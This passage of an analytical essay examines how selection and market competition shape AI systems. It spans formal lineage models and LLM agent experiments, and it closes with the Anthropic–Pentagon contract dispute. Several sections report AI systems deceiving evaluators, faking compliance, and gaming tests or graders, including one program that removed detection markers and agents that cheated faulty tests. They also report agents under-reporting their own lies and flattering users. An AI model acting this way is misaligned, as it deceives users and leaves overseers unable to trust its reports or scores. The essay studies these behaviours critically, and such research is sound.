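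Average fitness can fall in this model, whereas in biology it can't fall without mutation. If every program writes only a single, slightly worse successor, people have nothing better to fund, and fitness can fall towards zero. Harris says it would be odd for a capable AI to write worse successors, but that a temporary drop in fitness might be a necessary step towards later success.

The fittest AI today may therefore not have the most descendants later. For example, AI A might have a fitness of 3 but be a poor designer, so that all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. AI B might have a fitness of 1, but descendants with a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. B's line overtakes it in the fifth generation, and by the twentieth it makes up over 99% of their combined population.

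Harris measures this long-run success with the "lineage exponent":

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

Here Z(s) is the size of a program's line after s generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is the line's typical growth factor per generation, which is 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B. It is a geometric mean, so bad generations count heavily. A line that doubles in one generation and halves in the next returns to its original size and has an exponent of 1, although the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25.

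A program's exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because the parent's line includes everything the child's line will produce. If all the exponents exist, any branch that drops below the original program's exponent eventually shrinks to a negligible share, however well people fund it at first. Developers who test only what an AI can do now would miss how good it is at designing successors that people will fund, which is the trait that decides which line takes over.

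### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, f*, if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance, η (the Greek letter eta), of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. He calls the second condition "η-locking". When both conditions hold, nearly all running programs end up with fitness close to f*. If every program instead has only a minimum chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, this guarantees a minimum level of long-run growth, but average fitness can keep rising and falling.

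To see why, let f* be 10 and η be 10%, and compare locked programs whose fitness is above 9.5 with everything else. An unlocked program above 9.5 loses at least a tenth of its offspring to locked copies, so its unlocked line grows by a factor of at most 9 per generation. Programs at or below 9.5 grow by a factor of at most 9.5. But at least one locked line has a fitness above 9.5 and keeps all its offspring, so it outgrows both groups. The same argument works with 9.9 or 9.99 in place of 9.5.

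A drawback of this guarantee is that almost every running AI is eventually a locked copy that designs nothing new. Fitness also differs from usefulness to people, which Harris assumes it predicts only on average. If the average usefulness at each fitness level changes smoothly with fitness and has upper and lower limits, usefulness converges to the level associated with the highest fitness, which may or may not be good.

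If harm has no limit, a catastrophe remains possible even when fitness converges. Suppose each ordinary AI does 1 unit of good, but one in a million does 10 million units of damage. The average contribution is then about −9, although 99.9999% of the AIs are fine. The theorem guarantees that the share of low-fitness programs keeps shrinking, but not that it reaches zero, and no share above zero is safe if the damage is unlimited. People can refuse to fund a disastrous AI's descendants only after it has run.

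Without an upper limit on fitness, even the convergence fails. When η is 10%, programs with zero fitness can repeatedly make up almost 90% of the population while a few extremely fit ones keep raising the average fitness.

### Selection for deception

Harris also considers an evaluator whose score is the sum of real usefulness and successful deception. He assumes that AIs pass on the two traits independently, so a deceptive AI is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With η-locking and bounded fitness, selection then drives both traits to their highest reachable values.

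The table gives an invented example with four kinds of AI. In each round, each kind leaves a number of exact copies equal to its score.

| Kind of AI (invented) | Usefulness | Deception | Score | Share at start | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More useful, honest | 6 | 0 | 6 | 25% | 5% |
| More useful, deceptive | 6 | 2 | 8 | 25% | 90% |
| Less useful, honest | 4 | 0 | 4 | 25% | 0.1% |
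| Less useful, deceptive | 4 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 5% |

The evaluator would probably be pleased, because the average score rises from 6 to 7.8 and real usefulness also rises, from 5 to 5.9. But the share of deceptive AIs rises from 50% to 95%, so a record of increasingly useful AIs is not evidence that they are honest.

The result depends on deception raising an AI's score. If the evaluator catches and punishes enough liars, deception lowers the score and, by the same mathematics, selection favours honesty. But the theorem is about the best reachable strategy rather than the typical one. If clumsy lies lose two points and subtle ones gain one, the subtle liars will outcompete the others once some AI designs them. The result also depends on the independence assumption. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, selection would favour whichever combination of the two had the highest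 total score, which might include little deception.

Harsher penalties can favor AIs that fake compliance. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* gives an example in which genuine compliance reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking it reduces growth by 15%, and evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. When the penalty is 10% of growth, AIs that ignore people's wishes do best. Compliant AIs do best at 30%, but fakers do best at 90%, because evaluators sometimes punish compliant AIs by mistake but never catch the fakers.

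Flattery is a mild form of the same problem, and people don't always reward it. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot that the researchers had made more sycophantic. But people can only mark down flattery they notice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models the kind they miss, giving the chance that someone uses an AI as

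P = exp(−γ × (1 − s) × d²)

Here d is the gap between the person's values and the AI's model of them, γ is how strongly that gap puts people off, and s is the AI's sycophancy. If γ × d² is 2, people use the AI 14% of the time when it has no sycophancy (s = 0) and 82% of the time when s is 0.9, although its model of their values is no more accurate.

### Whether objective tests would help

Harris suggests using an AI's performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement, to decide how much computing power its descendants get. The AI would then gain nothing by charming an evaluator. He accepts that AIs could still exploit flaws in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. He claims only that automated tests may reduce selection for deceiving people.

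Such tests can be gamed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes a program bred by the Darwin Gödel Machine that was supposed to stop falsely reporting that it had used its tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect false reports. No person judged the program, but anyone who trusted its score would have drawn the wrong conclusion, so gaming a test can amount to deceiving people.

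*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a larger case, in which OpenAI evaluated roughly 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* also proves that more powerful search doesn't fix a bad test. AIs that aim at the wrong target improve their measured performance just as fast as they would with a correct test. Selection by real-world results can eventually correct the population, but the correction is very slow when the test is only slightly wrong, because the better-adapted AIs then have only a small advantage.

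Objective tests also leave out whatever people can't specify. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but no comparable test exists for sound advice or fair treatment of a customer. If developers relied on objective tests alone, selection wouldn't favor these qualities and could even work against them. Harris's remedy makes most sense for narrow technical work, combined with separate checks that don't affect which AIs get copied.

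### How far the model answers Cowen

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. The AIs in it don't communicate, form alliances or react to what people do. They can't change how they design successors in response to the other AIs around them. They also can't merge code or reuse parts of earlier systems, which real developers often do.

The model partly meets Cowen's demand. It includes human choice and proves, under stated conditions, Hendrycks's claim that selection rewards merely appearing useful. But the people in it are little more than a fixed rule for allocating computing power. They have no budgets or competitors, and they can't change the rule after an accident. In the model, no contract rewards an AI for good results, and no rival owner profits from exposing a competitor's deceptive AI. The model leaves out the constraints and incentives that Cowen and Hanson rely on, so it can't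 show that these would fail.

### Models with buyers and firms

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models people as responding to how AIs treat them. Copies of an AI share weights and hardware, so one fault can disable them all, and people then decide which AIs to restore. If people favour AIs that have helped them, helping uses resources in normal times but improves an AI's chance of being restored after a failure. If people always pick the right AIs and the AIs can't restore themselves, selection favours helpful behaviour in a share p/c of cases (capped at 100%), where p is the chance of a shared failure per generation and c is the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by helping.

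With p at 2% and c at 10%, the share is only 20%. It falls to zero once AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can. People could raise the share to 100% by also rewarding helpful AIs in normal times, if the extra reward made up for what the AIs lose by helping. This supports the economists' confidence in incentives, but only while AIs still need something from people.

Brennan and colleagues study the choice between finishing a task and obeying a rule. In their example, the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%, and all copies of an AI face the same conditions. A line whose copies always do the task dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. The line that grows fastest has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% obey the rule. If people never reward breaking the rule, selection favours AIs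 that never break it. Hendrycks's strict agent could therefore win in a world where cheating was never rewarded, although later training that rewarded only finished tasks could undo this.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proving Hanson's claim that competing AIs protect us from one another. In its model, a user chooses among several AI providers, none of which fully shares her aims. The result mainly requires that some weighted average of the providers' aims be close to her own. For example, a doctor might consult AIs from rival drug companies. Each AI aims to help patients recover but favors its own company's drugs, and these biases cancel out in the average.

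The user tries all the AIs and signs up with the best one. Any provider could win her business by offering a perfectly aligned AI. In equilibrium no provider would gain from doing so, so the result wouldn't be better by the weighted average of their aims either. That average is nearly the same as her own aims, so she must already be doing almost as well as she would with the perfectly aligned AI. If the average differs from her aims by at most ε, she loses at most 2ε.

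Collina and colleagues also tested whether such averages exist. They used 100 differently worded prompts to create AIs with slightly different judgements. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less error than the best single AI on ethical questions and more than 70% less on film ratings. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users and finds that it helps if providers can tailor their models to each user.

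A weighted average can't cancel a bias that every provider shares. If they all want people to spend more time with their products, no mixture of their aims will match those of a user who wants to spend less. The proof also assumes that the user can tell how well each AI would serve her, and a deceptive AI would prevent this. Competition therefore protects users best when providers' faults differ and users can detect them.

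Hanson expects customers to keep checking their AIs, but wary customers may not always help. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models developers, regulators and users. Incentives for regulators work well when users trust AI fully, but cooperation may break down when users' trust is conditional.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) looks at the firms that buy AI. These firms bear costs when an AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This supports Hanson, but the paper's main model has only one provider, so it doesn't cover races between developers, the kind of competition Hendrycks worries about most.

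*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) adds prices. Firms in this model give computing power to AI agents, which may divert some of it to their own tasks. As they divert more, computing power for useful work becomes scarcer and more valuable, which makes diversion less attractive. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits everyone. The disaster would reduce the return on useful work more than it would reduce the agents' reward for diverting, so prices restrain them less. The same economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. To estimate which is more likely, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their answers implied fairly little diversion "for now". Because these numbers are AI systems' guesses about how AI systems will behave, they are weak evidence that prices will be enough to limit diversion.

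## Experiments with competing language models

Researchers can also test these arguments by making language models compete in small artificial markets and games. A trait can become more common among such agents in three ways. Under selection, some agents drop out and others leave copies, so the trait can spread without any agent changing. In individual learning, an agent changes its behaviour after feedback on its own results. In imitation, an agent copies what it sees others doing. The covariance term of the Price equation covers selection, and the transmission term covers learning and imitation. A company can counter selection by changing which agents it keeps, learning by changing the feedback, and imitation by changing what agents see of each other's work.

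The experiments also differ in whether buyers could tell good work from bad, which is much of what Hanson and Hendrycks disagree about.

### Two markets for arithmetic

In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had no calculator. A typical question was (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (word fragment) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that agent's system prompt for a newcomer, which inherited nothing else.

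They also ran a control without money, in which rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. This showed how rewriting changes the prompts without selection. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
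| No selection | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

The control's rise to 67% was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model may write more careful prompts when asked to vary one. Some of the improvement under fines may therefore have come from the rewriting. The final gap between 94% and 67% was significant, so selection also contributed. In the token market, selection worked against any such tendency and clearly overcame it. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Their prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

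Accuracy fell even though nothing rewarded these agents for wrong answers. It was a correlated trait, meaning one that changes because it is linked to another trait under selection. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so the prompts that saved tokens also caused mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, so differences in token use account for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy.

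The Price equation shows how selection on one trait moves the other. If an agent's relative fitness falls by b for each extra token and depends on nothing else, then

Cov(fitness, accuracy) = −b × Cov(tokens, accuracy)

The result is negative as long as wordier agents are more accurate, so selection lowers accuracy even if no buyer ever looks at it.

A link like this can be broken. An agent with a calculator could be both brief and right, and would do very well in the token market. But some links are hard to foresee. Pilgrim and colleagues mention earlier research in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated ways.

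Both sides can cite these results. The fines have the same effect as buyers who check every answer, and Hanson expects such buyers to get the quality they insist on. The token charge has the same effect as buyers who look only at the bill, and Hendrycks could point to the cheap, useless agents that resulted. Pilgrim and colleagues write that these agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish AIs, although none of them was pursuing an interest of its own.

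However, the buyers in the market with fines caught every mistake at once and fined the agent five times the price of an answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. If they had noticed only one mistake in five, an agent that got everything wrong would have broken even on average. Most real buyers probably fall somewhere between these two detection rates, a range the experiment didn't cover. The experiment also used only one model, and the agents never traded or communicated with each other.

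### Learning to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied learning instead of selection. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They told the models to stay faithful to their source material. Each model wrote two versions of a text, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all 20 from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

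The researchers looked for five kinds of harmful content in two models, and it became more common after training in nine of the ten cases. The percentage increases are large, but several of the rates are small. Under the simpler method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more pitches in a thousand. Under the second method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing invented figures nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the remaining case, Llama's posts contained fewer invented figures after training, even though the audience liked the posts more.

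The link between winning and misleading is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Training raised Qwen's misrepresentation by 57% but brought almost no extra sales, since the trained model won only 50.08% of contests against its untrained version. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

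El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and education instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average, but disinformation in the campaign statements didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They had no control in which a model learned from randomly chosen texts, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from the training itself.

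The simulated buyers saw only the two pitches, so they had no way to detect a false claim. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou also asked real people, who had no way to detect false claims either, which of two pitches would make them more likely to buy. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. Outside an experiment, a customer could open the parcel, complain and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might reduce the problem by penalizing fabrication.

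A supplier also intervened, as Hanson would expect. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company blocked the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Learning to lie for a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents based on six leading models bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played both a client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who could compare their claims with the profiles. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

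The paper concludes that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, this term means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. But each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and honest and deceptive agents never competed as a population over many generations. The experiment tested individual learning, so it can't show that deception is stable in the biological sense.

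Even when the instructions didn't mention deception, the models already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any rewriting. They then won more often. GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 48%, while the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%.

Agents guided towards honesty also did well, and Gemini won every contract under this guidance. However, the auditor counted more than five separate deceptive claims per session from the honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi agents, compared with about 3.7 under neutral guidance, although they deceived in fewer of their turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as the number of deceptive claims. We therefore learn little about how a truthful bidder would have done.

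Strategies built on deception also worked better in new settings. Ying and colleagues tested strategies from one scenario in nine others. Gemini and Qwen agents guided towards deception won every time, while Qwen agents guided towards honesty won 67% of the time. This is plausible because a bidder can falsely claim ten years' experience in any industry, whereas a true selling point depends on the facts of the job.

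Hendrycks warned that selection might favour AIs that deceive themselves. Here, some agents that had been guided towards deception failed to report about 30% of their false claims when they assessed their own behaviour. But this isn't good evidence that they believed their own lies, because an agent that has learned to mislead clients may also mislead whoever asks for the assessment.

The client couldn't check anything, and the winner never had to do the work. Ying and colleagues list the lack of long-term reputation among their limitations. This limitation is serious because a contractor who can't deliver usually has trouble winning the next contract.

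### Buyers with some information

Two other studies gave buyers more information. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), twelve language models sold used cars to twelve others, which rated the sellers after each purchase. One fraudster ran several of the sellers and advertised bad cars as good ones. When one of these sellers got a poor rating, the fraudster replaced it with a new identity.

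On average, fraudulent sellers earned less than honest ones. When three of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, they took less than 5% of the revenue, and when nine were, they took between 10% and 17%. Buyers passed on more cars as fraud increased, and there were about 40% fewer bids with nine fraudulent sellers than with three. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while fraudulent sellers' ratings fell by about half, but buyers without special instructions didn't use this difference systematically. With six fraudulent sellers, buyers running on Gemini lost heavily overall. Their losses almost disappeared when Karten and colleagues told them to compare each car's price and description with the seller's record.

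The same study shows another way competition can go wrong, in a separate market where five honest firms sold identical goods and kept undercutting each other. In the basic setting, 87% of the firms running on Gemini and 67% of those running on GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, and prices ended up at more than three times cost. None of the firms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. Hanson's argument depends on there being many suppliers, but price competition removed most of them in two of the three cases.

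*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) found that reputation had only small and inconsistent effects. The study simulated expert services, like those of a doctor or a garage, where customers often can't tell whether they needed the expensive treatment. GPT-5.1 played four experts and four customers. The experts kept cheating over 16 rounds, even when customers could recognise them from earlier visits. Customers paid attention to the price but did not consider which treatment would be most profitable for the expert.

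Two measures did work. Fraud almost disappeared when the experts had instructions to care about other people's payoffs. In single-round markets, all the customers took part when a liability rule made experts solve the customer's problem, although experts could still overcharge them. This supports Hanson's confidence in liability more than his confidence in watchful customers. But the simulation enforced the rule automatically, whereas a real court would have to discover that the expert had done the wrong job, which is hard for the same reason it is hard for customers.

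### Cooperation across generations

Competition can also reward generosity. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a game in which a donor gives up some resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent does better by receiving and giving nothing. No pair met twice, so donors had to rely on reputation. They saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and how its partner in that turn had behaved before then. After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

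Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of five runs. Those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and those running on GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs. Small initial differences may have mattered. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

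The design combines selection with imitation and can't fully separate their effects. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Some of the change may therefore reflect how each model rewrites strategies, which is the problem Pilgrim and colleagues addressed with their control. The agents also knew that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for it.

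These models are now old, and follow-up studies have reached different conclusions about newer ones. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by betraying the other, but both players do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents then competed in populations of twelve until only one type remained.

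When the three types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type narrowly led in the other two. The most cooperative model was GPT-5.4 Mini, from the same company as GPT-4o, which had done worst in 2024.

When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong at random, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Agents that held eight of the twelve places would take over in 67% of runs by chance alone, and aggressive agents exceeded that figure for only three of the twelve combinations. So the errors mostly removed the advantage of cooperating but gave aggression no consistent advantage.

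The results were much worse in Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant instructed to be either selfish or public-spirited. The assistants played games about public goods and shared resources, and users tended to copy the set-up of anyone who had earned more. In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish assistants. These groups got only 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible total payoff to the best, compared with 57% to 91% for groups of four.

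Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether group size or the method of selection explains the conflict. A comparison within the study by Willis and colleagues suggests that it is group size. An agent that plays one partner repeatedly can punish betrayal by refusing to cooperate. In an anonymous group of 64, where each agent knows only how many others cooperated, refusing to cooperate hurts everyone else and has little effect on the culprit. Willis and colleagues therefore call for giving agents reputations, letting them communicate or limiting what they may do.

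The assistants don't learn from one game to the next, but their users imitate each other, dropping some set-ups and copying others, so the population of assistants undergoes selection. This resembles a real market, although the simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Users can see how much an assistant earns, but not how it affects everyone else.

### Cheating by imitation

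The largest of these studies, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), involved no selection. It consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited special tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

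When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once agents could see a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did.

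Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance as permission, and that a teammate's code also shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. A rejection label removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

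A timely warning worked better. When one cheat appeared without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in a comparable experiment where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The cheating didn't always last. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. The cheating spread quickly but showed little of the retention that natural selection requires.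 That could change if developers trained new models on the record, though Vaid regards the effect as an open question.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

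The automatic check that stood in for a buyer rejected every honest program and accepted the ones that cheated, so it favored cheating. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The experiment with the reviewer shows why a buyer who detects cheating may also need to keep other agents from seeing how it was done.

### Whether competition breeds harmful traits

The market with fines and the market with token charges were equally competitive, but the first produced accurate agents and the second produced useless ones, so these experiments don't show that competition by itself breeds harmful traits. They do show that competition can produce harm that no agent intends, and that buyers can cause it by rewarding another trait, such as brevity. Hendrycks's argument depends on both findings, but it also depends on real buyers resembling the ones who check nothing.

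The evidence about deception is weaker than the papers' titles suggest. El and Zou put agents in front of audiences that couldn't catch a lie, as did Ying and colleagues, and neither study let honest and deceptive agents compete over generations. Harris proved that selection favours deception when deception raises an AI's score. To find out when that happens in practice, someone could repeat the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues with prompts that vary in honesty and buyers who catch 10%, 50% or 90% of lies.

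Even that experiment would leave out Hendrycks's most worrying case, an agent that serves its buyer well by harming someone else. In these markets, the main victims were the buyers, who had good reason to object once they found out.

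## What buyers, courts and governments have rewarded so far

Real customers, courts and governments have also begun to reward and punish AI suppliers, sometimes over the traits that Hanson and Hendrycks argue about. These cases are harder to interpret than the experiments because nobody can rerun them with a control, and a supplier may lose a contract for several reasons at once. A lost contract is also weak evidence of natural selection unless the same preference persists and later systems resemble the winners.

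### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon at first didn't regard these limits as a security risk, and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

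In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on killing without human control and on surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. In February, he told Anthropic that other suppliers had "never raised" its concerns and gave it three days to agree.

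Anthropic refused. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems.

Anthropic's rivals accepted the Pentagon's wording. Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story carried by Hiru News. In May, the Pentagon cleared eight firms, but not Anthropic, to supply AI for its classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent (2026) that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

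This resembles Hendrycks's prediction that the agent with fewer side-constraints wins, but the suppliers differed in their contracts and not necessarily in how scrupulous their models were. The California court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, since the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". This is closer to Hendrycks's argument because the request concerns how the AI itself behaves. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that the company rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Whichever account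 is right, the Pentagon, a very large customer, made the request.

Some refusals protect no one. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, so a model that refuses it less often may simply work better.

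#### Which trait the government punished

The California judge ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company afterwards, telling it "we are very close here". If she is right, the government punished Anthropic more for arguing publicly about the two limits than for the limits themselves.

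OpenAI's agreement could help separate the two explanations. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI accepts use for "all lawful purposes" but says that it runs its own safety checks and won't supply models without safety training. It also claims the same two red lines as Anthropic. If those red lines are binding, the Pentagon was willing to accept limits from a supplier it hadn't fallen out with. But Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls the claim about surveillance "misleading at best". If Transformer is right, the successful supplier only appeared to have limits, which would support Hendrycks's warning that appearances can be enough.

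On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block authorised uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Nobody fully understands how these models work, and the courts also drew different conclusions from this. The California judge concluded that Claude was no riskier than any other model. At the appeal hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

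In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The rulings affect how much a supplier loses by keeping limits. Hegseth had banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The California judge found this ban illegal but said the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The appeals court let the Pentagon keep barring Claude from defence work. So the law may protect a cautious supplier from losing its other customers, but it doesn't oblige the government to buy from that supplier. Hanson's argument depends on buyers who want restraint as well as courts that enforce contracts.

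#### One buyer among many

Four companies, including Anthropic, signed agreements in 2025 to develop military versions of their AI. If the Pentagon had dropped one of them at random, it would have had a one-in-four chance of dropping Anthropic, so the count alone is weak evidence of selection. Hegseth's order is better evidence because it applies the same preference to every later contract.

But Michael also gave ordinary commercial reasons. He told Vincent that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. He also said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than either. As a party to the dispute, he had an interest in saying this, but speed and quality probably mattered too.

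Other buyers did the opposite. The Decoder reported that Claude became the most popular app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, after the dispute became public. The National Security Agency reportedly kept using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban, presumably for its skill at cyberwarfare. One defence official who paid for Claude privately told Vincent that it did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems, which don't let users build agents.

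Of these buyers, only the app's new users seem to have rewarded the limits. The NSA and the official wanted a capable tool. A supplier with a good enough product can apparently keep a limit that a big customer dislikes, but it might not if its rivals had better models.

### Products people get attached to

Users of GPT-4o rewarded flattery before many of them objected to it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model, then the main one in ChatGPT, and it began praising almost anything people told it. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. People who tried the new version before its release tended to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company withdrew it within days, after users complained and mocked it.

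When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend, and the company soon brought the old model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o again in February 2026, when only about 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

The ratings changed the model through training, which is learning, while the advance trial was selection between two versions. Both favoured flattery. Cowen expected AIs to evolve to please us, and for a few days this model went too far in doing so. The public then reacted against it, so the same population of users can reward a trait one answer at a time and reject it once they see it described.

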